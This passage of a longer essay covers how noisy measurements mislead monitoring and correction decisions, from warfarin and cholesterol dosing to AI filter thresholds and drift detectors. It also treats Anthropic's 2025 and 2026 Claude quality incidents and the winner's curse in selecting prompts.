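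Longer evaluation periods can also help when one company judges another. In laboratory experiments on contracts that pay suppliers according to how much of the demand they meet, *Inventory Service-Level Agreements* (Katok, Thomas and Davis, 2008) found that longer review periods generally worked better than shorter ones because they gave suppliers more reliable feedback. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. *The Performance Effect of Feedback Frequency and Detail* (Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez, 2017) varied whether 800 professionals at an insurance repair company received customer-satisfaction feedback weekly or monthly, and how detailed it was. More detailed or more frequent feedback did not always improve their work.

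Following recent figures can still be the right choice. Liu, Letchford and Svetunkov (2022) argue in *Naïve Newsvendor Adjustments* that even chasing the latest demand can be useful under certain conditions, and their experiments support this. Holding a decision for ten periods is a good idea only when underlying demand is stable.

### Warfarin doses

Doctors adjust warfarin doses using a blood test, the international normalised ratio (INR), which rises as the blood takes longer to clot. The usual target range is 2 to 3. Patients below it have too little protection against clots, and the risk of bleeding grows above it. After each test, the doctor has to decide whether the result justifies a new dose, whereas the Ontario doctors were deciding whether to prescribe warfarin at all.

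Rose, Ozonoff and colleagues (2009), in *Warfarin dose management affects INR control*, followed 3,961 patients at 94 American clinics for an average of 15 months. They modelled when clinicians usually change a dose, and used the model to predict how many changes each patient would have. Patients whose number of changes was close to the prediction had the best control, spending 70.1% of the time in the target range, compared with 62.0% for those with more changes than predicted and 65.8% for those with fewer.

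On average, the clinicians changed the dose when the INR was 1.8 or lower or 3.2 or higher. Rose and colleagues estimated by simulation that waiting until it reached 1.7 or 3.3 would raise the time in range from 68% to 74%, which seems a large gain for such a small change in the limits. The estimate comes from a model of observational data, and illness, diet or missed pills could have caused both the unstable results and the extra dose changes. Rose and colleagues called for a randomised trial to confirm it.

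Studies of a single out-of-range result are a more direct test of whether to adjust. Schulman, Melinyshyn and colleagues (2010) studied otherwise stable patients with an occasional out-of-range test, comparing those who changed a single dose with those who kept to their normal dose. When the initial INR was between 1.6 and 3.6, the groups' INRs did not differ two weeks later. They concluded that the choice made little or no difference, and that it seemed reasonable to keep the dose and test again in about two weeks. But a single dose change is a mild intervention, so the study is weaker evidence about lasting changes to the weekly dose.

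According to Remer, Gu and colleagues in *Management strategies following slightly out-of-range INRs*, the American College of Chest Physicians similarly suggests keeping the dose unchanged when a previously stable patient has a result up to 0.5 outside the range, and retesting within two weeks. Its guidelines class this as a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence. At least one clinic service already had a policy of leaving the dose unchanged after an isolated result of up to 3.4 in a patient without symptoms. Banet, Waterman and colleagues evaluated that policy in *Warfarin dose reduction vs watchful waiting for mild elevations*.

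The best evidence for adjusting comes from RE-LY, a large trial that compared warfarin with a newer drug, dabigatran. Its dosing rule left the dose alone when the INR was in range and changed the weekly dose by 10–15% when it was not. Van Spall and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Variation in warfarin dose adjustment practice is responsible for differences* that the way centres and countries adjusted doses explained why some kept patients in range better than others. The researchers say in Cardiovascular Business' *Struggling with warfarin?* that following a simple rule like RE-LY's was associated with better control.

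The RE-LY rule calls for dose changes at smaller deviations than Rose's simulation or the guidelines support, so the evidence does not settle exactly when to adjust. But all three leave the dose alone when a result is in range, and the RE-LY rule limits each change to a modest fraction of the dose. Its success may owe as much to consistency as to its particular limits, since staff who follow a written rule can't react more strongly to a result that alarms them.

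### Cholesterol tests

Researchers have measured both the noise and the drift in cholesterol levels, so we can work out how much a new reading should count. *Monitoring Cholesterol Levels* (Glasziou, Irwig and colleagues, 2008) used data from a trial of 9,014 heart patients in Australia and New Zealand, half of whom took 40 mg of the cholesterol-lowering drug pravastatin. The trial measured cholesterol at six months, at one year and then annually up to five years.

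A single reading had a standard deviation of about 0.40 mmol/L around the patient's true level, or 7% of the average, so it could be 0.8 mmol/L too high or too low. The average true level of patients on the drug rose by only about 0.03 mmol/L a year. Some patients' levels changed more than others', but the variation from real change took three to four years to exceed the variation from noise.

Glasziou and colleagues then considered patients whose true level had settled at 4.5 mmol/L, with a target of below 5.0. If these patients are tested after one year, 14% of the tests will be falsely high and 0.87% will correctly show a level above 5.0, or 16 false alarms for each correct one. That ratio falls to 1.6 after three years and about 1 after five. American guidance at the time suggested testing as often as every four to six months. Glasziou and colleagues suggested that every three to five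 years might be enough for patients who kept taking the drug and had reached their target, with a repeat test within a few weeks if one reading was high.

Waiting also has drawbacks. By the fifth year, 21% of these patients would have a true level above 5.0. In addition, 19% of the patients given pravastatin had permanently stopped taking it by the end of the trial. Stopping is a special cause, and a much larger one than drift. Glasziou and colleagues thought that prescription refill records or a friendly question might be better ways to detect it, but they acknowledged that doctors might be unwilling to wait so long between tests.

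The variance of patients' true changes grew roughly in proportion to time for the first four years, much as it would in a random walk. Assuming a random walk, the gain formula gives how far a doctor should move the estimate of a patient's true level toward a new reading. The variance of real change over a year was 0.047, compared with a noise variance of about 0.16, so the doctor should move the estimate about 41% of the way toward each reading if tests are annual and about 14% if they are monthly. When tests are more frequent, each reading should change the estimate less, because the noise in a reading stays the same while the system has had less time to change.

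### Weekly changes to a filter's cut-off

The participants in these studies were students, patients and repair professionals, so the argument about AI filters has to rest on arithmetic. Suppose a filter gives each of a chatbot's answers a risk score and blocks those above a cut-off. Each week, the team audits 500 conversations and counts the bad answers that got through. The true failure rate would stay at 2% if the team left the cut-off alone, but every week the team moves it by as much as it thinks will bring the rate back to 2%.

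This is rule 2, and it raises the standard deviation of the weekly count from 3.1 to 4.4 failures. Counts of 17 or more occur in about 8% of weeks instead of 2.6%, so the team sees about three times as many alarming weeks as it would have if it had done nothing, and each one seems to require another change.

The average failure rate is still about 2%, so the harm is easy to overlook. In some weeks the filter is too loose, and in others it is too strict and blocks sound answers. Users who ask the same question in different weeks may get different treatment. If each further tightening blocks more additional sound answers than the one before, moving the cut-off back and forth also blocks more of them on average than holding it steady would.

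The team is also unlikely to know its own gain, which makes small corrections safer. Suppose it thinks a change in the cut-off will lower the failure rate by half a point, but the real effect is a full point. Its actual gain is then twice what it intended. An intended gain of 1 becomes 2, and the failure rate never settles. An intended gain of 0.3 becomes 0.6, which adds 43% to the variance instead of 18%. An intended gain of 0.1 becomes 0.2, which adds only 11%.

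Delay makes large corrections even riskier. If the audit takes an extra week, the team sets week three's cut-off using results from week one. It then sets week four's cut-off using results from week two, which predate the week-three correction, so it corrects the same error again. With this delay, a gain of 0.3 adds 24% to the variance, and full correction makes the swings grow without limit.

MacGregor's objection also applies here, because a filter's surroundings change. New kinds of questions arrive, people find new ways around the filter, and a cut-off that was right in January may be wrong by the summer. If the true rate drifts by about half a point a year, the team does best to correct about a tenth of each weekly error. It could get much the same result by changing the cut-off every couple of months, based on the average of the weeks in between. This would also leave each setting in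 place long enough for the team to learn something about it.

Correcting a tenth of each error is much too slow for a sudden fault. If a faulty release raised the failure rate from 2% to 6%, nearly half of the excess would remain after seven weekly corrections. The team would also have tightened the filter to make up for a fault it could have removed by rolling back the release.

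## False alarms and missed failures in AI monitoring

A team needs a rule for deciding when a reading is bad enough to investigate, because a bad week can result from a faulty release or from chance. Any such rule can produce false alarms and missed failures. A false alarm signals that the system has changed when it has not. A missed failure is a real change that nobody flags or that people attribute to noise. If a team tries to avoid false alarms by investigating only worse readings, it will miss more failures unless it also collects more or better data.

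### Where the noise comes from

In the weekly audit of 500 conversations, the only noise came from which conversations happened to be sampled. Live systems are usually noisier.

One reason is that conversations from the same user tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 500 conversations come from 100 users with five each, and the correlation between failures in one user's conversations is 0.2. The variance of the weekly count is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times what it would be if failures were independent. Counts of 17 or more occur nearly three times as often, although the true failure rate is still 2%.

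The mix of users and tasks also changes, which can change the failure rate. *MonitrLLM* (2026) combines language model transcripts with users' own reports of how things turned out. Users reported failure in 30.0% of the conversations in which they sent a follow-up and in 12.0% of those with a single exchange. Since 61.5% of conversations had a follow-up, the overall failure rate was about 23%. If the share with a follow-up rose to 80%, as it was for coding tasks in this sample, the overall rate would be about 26% without any change in the model. But people often send a follow-up because the first answer failed, so a rise in follow-ups could mean the model has got worse.

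Graders miss some failures. *MonitrLLM* describes a conversation that looked productive and got a positive rating, but the user's note on the outcome showed it had failed. An AI judge working from the transcript would probably have passed it.

Models and judges can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* describes this problem at Airbnb, where language models write reference answers and score other models' output. When Airbnb regenerated the reference answers from identical inputs, about three-quarters of them changed, and the same judge's scores moved by about 1% between runs on the same data. Airbnb was looking for improvements of only 1–3%. If each run's score has a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a version that is truly one point better will score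 worse about one time in four.

Airbnb's remedy was to store every reference and score and reuse them whenever the same input, output and settings came up again. More than half of the outputs from competing versions were identical, so reusing scores removed a lot of noise created by the testing process. This makes a comparison repeatable but not necessarily accurate, because a wrong stored score stays wrong in every later comparison. Saberidokht therefore also wants a conclusion to hold up with a different judge, which matters even more if the team has been tuning its prompt against the first judge's scores.

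### Many metrics, many alarms

Few teams watch only one number. Suppose a team tracks 20 independent metrics, and each one crosses its limit by chance in 2.6% of weeks, as the audit count does with a limit of 17. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is:

1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁰ ≈ 41%

If nothing were wrong, the team would have a false alarm in about two weeks out of five. In practice the metrics overlap, because the team may compute several of them from the same conversations. This overlap concentrates the false alarms in fewer weeks, but they still average about 27 a year.

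How likely an alarm is to be real depends on how often real faults occur. Suppose the failure rate doubles, from 2% to 4%, in 2% of weeks. In such a week the count will reach 17 and set off an alarm about 78% of the time. Over 10,000 weeks, the rate would double in 200, producing about 157 real alarms. The other 9,800 weeks would produce about 252 false ones. So only 38% of the 409 alarms would be real.

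That figure depends heavily on the 2%. A team that changes its system constantly might see the rate double in 10% of weeks, in which case 77% of its alarms would be real. Most teams would have to estimate how often such faults occur.

A stricter limit makes alarms more trustworthy but misses more faults. The table shows the effect of changing the limit in the weekly audit.

| Alarm at | False alarms, one metric | Weeks with a false alarm, 20 metrics | Doublings caught in the first week | Alarms that are real |
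|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 failures | 13% | 94% | 94% | 13% |
| 17 failures | 2.6% | 41% | 78% | 38% |
| 20 failures | 0.3% | 6% | 53% | 78% |
| 21 failures | 0.1% | 3% | 44% | 86% |

The last row is roughly what a Bonferroni correction would require. This standard adjustment divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of metrics, so that 20 metrics together raise about as many false alarms as one did before. It cuts the share of weeks with a false alarm from 41% to 3%, but most doublings of the failure rate then go undetected in the first week. If a fault persists, the team will usually catch it later. The average wait for an alarm rises from 1.3 weeks to 2.3, and users encounter twice the normal number of failures during that time.

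Collecting more data is a better remedy than setting a stricter limit. A 38% chance that failures have doubled is too low to justify rewriting a prompt but high enough to justify auditing another 500 conversations from the same week. If the second audit also finds at least 17 failures, the probability of a real fault rises to about 95%. Otherwise, it falls to about 12%.

### Drift detectors with nothing to detect

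Checking whether an output was right can take weeks or cost too much, so many teams also monitor the inputs. A drift detector compares recent inputs with a reference set and raises an alarm when the two look different. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested how often five common detectors raised an alarm when nothing had changed.

He used a standard dataset of about 30,000 records with 14 features, such as age, and simulated 30 days of monitoring. Each day's batch was a random draw from the reference data, so any alarm was false. He then ran a second simulation in which people's recorded ages gradually rose over ten days, and measured the share of those days on which each detector raised an alarm. He repeated every test with five random seeds.

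Banks have long used the population stability index in credit scoring. It sorts a feature's values into bins, usually ten, and adds up the differences between the recent and reference shares in each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Least-squares density difference and maximum mean discrepancy compare all the features at once. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones.

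| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Drift days caught, 5-year shift | Drift days caught, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
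| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

With batches of 50, the population stability index raised an alarm every day. Its usual limit of 0.2 is the same for every batch size, although smaller batches produce more noise. With ten equal bins and no drift, sampling alone produces an average index of about 9 divided by the batch size. That average is 0.045 for a batch of 200 but 0.18 for a batch of 50, which is so close to the limit that at least one of 14 monitored features will nearly always exceed it.

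These false alarms came with little extra detection. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected large shifts slightly more often than the index did, with far fewer false alarms, though the index did better on the smallest shift. Maximum mean discrepancy had almost no false alarms but never detected the drift, so a team that chose it for its low false alarm rate would have missed the drift.

Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms but also reduced detection. His detailed results do not support this, because they show the same number of false alarms with and without the correction and give no detection rates for the corrected versions. The statistical tests also raised oddly few false alarms. A test with a 5% significance level should raise one on about 1.5 days in 30, but these averaged 0.6 or fewer. The result for the population stability index is large and easy to explain,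 but other teams should not expect so few false alarms from the statistical tests on their own data.

A false alarm from a drift detector can also trigger a change automatically, without anyone deciding to make it. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners from 11 countries and found that monitoring often triggers automatic responses, such as retraining the model. A team that connected automatic retraining to the index at batches of 50 would retrain its model every day for a month for no reason.

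### Raising an alarm only when performance falls

A drift alarm can correctly detect a change in inputs and still leave the team with nothing to fix, because inputs can change a great deal without making a model less accurate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose D3M, a method designed to raise an alarm only when performance has fallen, without needing to know the correct answers.

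The method relies on disagreement between models. Many slightly different models could fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on inputs where the deployed model is likely to be wrong. D3M works in three steps:

1. During training, it learns a range of plausible versions of the model's final layer instead of a single version.
2. Before deployment, it draws many batches of familiar data. For each batch, it samples a number of plausible versions and records how often the most dissenting one disagrees with the deployed model. This shows how much disagreement is normal.
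3. In deployment, it computes the same figure for each new batch and raises an alarm if the figure exceeds, say, 90% or 95% of the normal ones.

The researchers tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and then ran it on each later half-year. The records changed over time but the model's accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the alternatives. In another test, they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and gave it increasing numbers of patients from other age groups. Its accuracy fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the drop.

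Small batches remain a problem for D3M. On three other datasets where the model had definitely got worse, D3M detected the decline in 69%, 74% and 99% of tests with batches of 50, while keeping false alarms on familiar data below 10%. On the first, a heart disease dataset, detection fell to 25% with batches of 20, and results varied widely between runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave users to choose a batch size based on how many false alarms they can tolerate. D3M also needs a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, so a team with a chatbot could not use it as it stands.

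### How false alarms lead to missed failures

People stop responding to alarms when they get too many false ones. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers in 2021 and 2022 about how they keep their systems running. Many had put an alert on every input feature and every prediction. When there were too many metrics, the engineers grew tired of false alarms and silenced alerts, which could make them miss real drops in performance.

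One engineer at a large company said that people typically ignore most alerts and that 90% of alerts "aren't immediate." This is not a false-alarm rate, because an alert can be real without being urgent. The engineer could remember only one occasion in years when an alert had meant getting up at night to fix something. Ignoring such alerts is a reasonable response to experience, but a serious one will look just like dozens of others and may be ignored with them.

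Another engineer said that newcomers "freak out in the first 2 rotations" of on-call duty because they do not know where to look. The company has them shadow a colleague until they know the patterns. This is the closest thing in the interviews to a direct report of overreaction, and it suggests that experience reduces overreaction, possibly so much that people start to underreact. The company was also building a model to hide the kinds of alerts that engineers had rarely acted on. That would reduce fatigue, but if engineers had been wrong to ignore some kind of alert, the model would learn to hide it.

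Alert thresholds are often guesses. An engineer at a cloud-computing company said that the infrastructure for alerts was easy to build but that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the thresholds. Respondents to the survey by Naveed and colleagues also mentioned noisy alerts, alert fatigue and trouble setting thresholds, though only about a third of them answered the question about difficulties.

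### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which uses Claude models to read and edit a programmer's files. In March 2026, users began to complain that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three separate changes the company had made.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, the model had been slightly less capable on most tasks at medium effort, but much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on April 7 the company changed the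 default back to high.

On March 26 Anthropic released a change meant to save users money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so again at every later step of the session. The model kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

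On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. It told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

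Anthropic had been investigating the complaints since early March. It says they were at first "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback", and that neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked more like a general, inconsistent decline than a single fault. A run of unrelated complaints about an unchanged product would look the same.

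The three changes were different kinds of mistake. Anthropic knew that medium effort would reduce quality somewhat but misjudged how much users would mind, which better monitoring might not have prevented. The memory bug was a special cause that Anthropic's tests could not detect. The prompt instruction was a small change with a small effect, which the first set of evaluations was too narrow to reveal.

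While the company was investigating, a user named Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her own session files, containing 234,760 actions by the agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports her findings that the agent had shifted from studying the code first toward editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but it is consistent with the symptoms she described. Because she counted what the agent did at every step, she had far more data than a tally of complaints or failed tasks would have given her. Some users told *Fortune* that they felt "gaslit" by a first response that seemed to imply nothing was wrong. A company that mistakes a real failure for noise can lose the trust of the people whose reports it needs.

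Anthropic said it would have more of its staff use the public version, run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually. Gradual release also gives it a comparison group.

### The September 2025 case

In August and early September 2025, users reported worse answers from several of Anthropic's Claude models. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the reports had first looked like normal variation, but the cause was three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

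Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs. From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the model drop the most likely next word. The company released its first fixes at the start of September and its last on September 18.

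The first stage was hard to see because so few requests were affected. Suppose the routing error raised the failure rate of the affected requests from 2% to 50%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would rise only from 2% to 2.4%, or from 10 failures to 12 in an audit of 500. The count would reach 17 in about one week in ten. If 16% of requests were affected for a whole week, the audit would find about 48 failures. Most users noticed nothing in the first weeks, but the error was a serious problem for those it affected. The routing was "sticky", so someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

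Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a fault related to one of the bugs. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the deeper bug.

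After this case, Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and run them continuously on its live systems. In 2026 its evaluations again failed to reproduce what users were reporting. This does not show that the earlier remedies were useless, because the new problems were in the Claude Code product, outside the model-serving system where the 2025 bugs had been, and the company could immediately confirm that the serving system was working properly.

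User reports were essential in both cases. Anthropic thanked users in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. But these two cases cannot show how often a wave of complaints is justified, because companies rarely publish long accounts of complaints that proved unfounded. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Willison (2025) found one of the 2025 bugs notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

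### How much data it takes to see a 3% drop

The 3% drop in the 2026 case is small compared with the noise in most evaluations. Anthropic does not give the starting score or say whether it means percentage points, so suppose that a model's success rate fell from 80% to 77%. A team tests the old and new versions on separate sets of items and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. The number of items it needs for each version is:

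items per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 0.80 and 0.77, the formula gives about 2,900 items per version. With 500 items per version, the team would detect the drop only about one time in five. If Anthropic meant 3% of the original score, a fall from 80% to 77.6%, the team would need about 4,500 items per version.

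The number of items required is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so large failures are much easier to find. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes only about 80 items per version. An evaluation can therefore be good at catching a broken release and still have little chance of catching a slightly harmful line in a prompt.

Giving both versions the same items can help a lot, because only the items on which they differ matter. Suppose the new version fails on 6% of items that the old one got right and succeeds on 3% that the old one got wrong. The net drop is still three points, but about 780 items are enough to detect it. If the models' answers vary from run to run, more items will flip in both directions by chance. If 12% flip to failure and 9% to success, the test needs about 1,800 items. Pairing works best when a team has already reduced the randomness in its evaluation,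 as Airbnb did.

A team that can't check so many items at once can combine evidence over time with methods such as CUSUM, a chart that adds up small deviations from the expected value until the total is large enough to notice.

The drop Anthropic found should also be treated with some caution, because a company that runs many evaluations on many lines of a prompt should expect a few to show a drop by chance, just as a team with 20 metrics should expect false alarms. Finding the same drop in two models makes chance less likely, though not by as much as a second, independent evaluation would. Withdrawing the instruction was still sensible, because weak evidence can be enough to undo a change that is easy to reverse and may be doing harm. The instruction was four days old, its only purpose was to make answers shorter, and users were already complaining.

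### What is known about the operators

No published study appears to measure how often people who run AI systems mistake noise for a real change, or dismiss a real change as noise. The existing evidence is mostly from interviews and surveys, which show that the conditions for both errors are common.

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports that practitioners who build applications on language models described an endless cycle of collecting new cases, changing the prompt and testing again. They usually tested small changes with what the study calls a "gut-check". One practitioner tried about 100 queries and kept the system prompt if the results looked good. A sample of that size can't reliably distinguish one prompt from another that fails twice as often. A prompt that fails 2% of the time will produce two or fewer failures in 100 queries about 68% of the time, and one that fails 4% of the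 time will do so about 23% of the time.

The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed also described how quick fixes pile up. Retraining a model takes a long time, so they often respond to a fault by adding a rule or filter. One engineer's team had a customer-support chatbot that might invent a shop's opening hours, so they blocked any suggested reply that mentioned a time. Another engineer said that removing old filters was too risky even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might have come to depend on them. Each of these filters may have been a sound response to a real fault, but any that a team adds in response to noise will probably stay as well.

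Many people responsible for medical AI tools have no regular series of measurements to overreact to. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe, most of whose AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. The radiologists most often monitored AI by going back and comparing its results with radiologists' reports by hand. Automated and statistical methods were much rarer. Some departments relied on staff to flag cases where the AI seemed wrong, but struggled to get them to do so consistently because it added to their work. The number of flagged cases then depends on how busy staff are as well as on how often the AI fails.

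Other authors have recognised that operators can react too much or too little. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a safety analysis of systems that use machine learning, counts it as unsafe for an operator to change a model too early, without proper analysis, or too late. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of research on people who work alongside AI, describes people doubting a machine too much, especially after it has failed, and monitoring it too little. That research mostly concerns trust in a machine's individual decisions. Nobody has shown that people react similarly to a weekly failure rate, though it is reasonable to expect that they do.

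A company could study the question using its existing records of a metric's weekly readings, the sample size behind each reading, and the dates of changes to the prompt and filters. It could count how often the team made changes after readings within the normal range, and check whether the metric improved more after those changes than after similar readings when the team did nothing. It could also measure how long the team took to respond to faults that it later confirmed.

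## How noisy tests select the wrong fix

Once a team decides that an alarm is real, it must choose a fix. It might write 20 candidate prompts, run them all on the same test set and release the one that scores best. Teams choose filters and model versions in a similar way. But a test score is another noisy measurement, so the best score probably reflects luck as well as quality, and the chosen fix will tend to score lower after release.

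### The winner's curse

Suppose the test set has 400 items and a candidate's true score is 80%. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the measured score, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. A single candidate is about as likely to score too high as too low. However, the team picks the highest of 20 scores, and if all 20 candidates are equally good, the highest score belongs to the luckiest one:

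expected overstatement = standard error × expected maximum of K draws

K is the number of candidates, and the draws come from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 20 draws averages 1.87, so if the candidates' errors are independent, the winner looks about 3.7 points better than it is. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Ranking prompts by score tends to select those that got lucky on the test, just as ranking police blocks by shootings tends to select those that had bad luck.

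The team expects a success rate of 83.7% but gets 80%. The measured failure rate rises from 16.3% to 20%, an increase of nearly a quarter, although nothing has changed since the release. If the team mistakes this for a new problem and writes another 20 prompts, the best-scoring one will probably look just as good in testing and drop just as much after release.

But some drops after a release have causes other than the winner's curse. If the system scored 74% on 400 fresh items, that would be three standard errors below 80%. Chance alone would produce a score that low only about two times in a thousand, so the team should look for a fault.

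Testing does help when candidates differ in quality, as they usually do. Suppose their true scores vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The weighting used earlier for the 40 product areas gives 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, so only a fifth of the winner's lead over the 80% average is real. The best of 20 would score about 84.2% on average and have a true score of about 80.8%. Releasing it is still the team's best choice, but the gain is 0.8 points instead of the apparent 4.2. The candidate with the highest true score would average 81.9%, about a point more than the one the team selects using the noisy test.

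### Testing every candidate on the same items

The figure of 3.7 points assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, as if each candidate were tested on its own 400 items. When all the candidates share one set, part of the error is common to all of them, because an unusually easy set raises every score. The rest is specific to each candidate, which may happen to suit these particular items. The common part cannot change which candidate wins, so only the specific part contributes to the winner's curse. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of r, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r).

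The table shows the overstatement in points for equally good candidates on 400 items.

| Candidates | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Near-identical prompts mostly fail on the same test items, so picking the best of them exaggerates the winner's score less than picking among prompts that fail on different items. Their scores still share an error that depends on which items are in the test set. This error averages zero over many test sets, but a team has only one, and if it is easier than real traffic, every candidate will do worse in deployment than it did on the test. Running the current version on the same items and measuring the difference between its score and each candidate's removes most of this error.

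In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on public leaderboards, which rank AI models by their scores on a shared set of tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each one, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks had two of the largest corrections, 3.07 and 3.86 points.

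On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of the 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2%, a score about 0.9 points too high. The record had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of them may have been real improvements, but their size alone is weak evidence of that. Halving the 0.9-point overstatement would take about four times as many tasks.

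### Automated prompt search

Software can write and test prompts far faster than people can, so it is more likely to find one that scores well by chance. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a small selection set, which was the same in every round. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 items that were not used in the loop.

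The researchers fixed their main hypotheses before the runs. When the selection set had 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unseen items. With 256 items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. On a question-classification task, the larger set also led to better prompts, raising the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no clear difference on school mathematics problems.

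Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a tool that searches for better prompts automatically. With 16 validation items, the gain on the question task was 38.8 points by GEPA's scores, but the real gain was 19.2. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the scored gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. This finding applies to the scores GEPA uses to choose prompts, not to its published gains, which its developers measured on separate test sets.

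In other recent studies, gains mostly shrank on new data but did not vanish. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 on test data. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that used only 24 validation tasks and a noisy judge. The chosen prompt still raised the score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, though that was less than the validation gain. The clearest reversal is in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), where a gain of 15.6 points in one run became a loss of 3.2 on unseen data.

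A small test can also hide a real difference. Two prompts in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tied at 16 correct out of 24, but differed by more than eight points on another 120 examples.

Reusing the test set in later rounds can also lead a team to reject real improvements. Suppose last round's winner has a true score of 80% but scored 83.7% on these 400 items. A new candidate with a true score of 82% and independent errors has less than a one-in-five chance of beating 83.7%, so the team would probably reject it because the current version had been lucky. Hu and Tang call this possibility lock-in. Their later rounds are consistent with it, because the measured gains from changes accepted after the first replacement were inflated less than the model for fresh test items predicted. However, they did not isolate the cause, and drawing new items every round did not improve the final result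 in the one setting where they tried it.

### How approved updates can make a system worse

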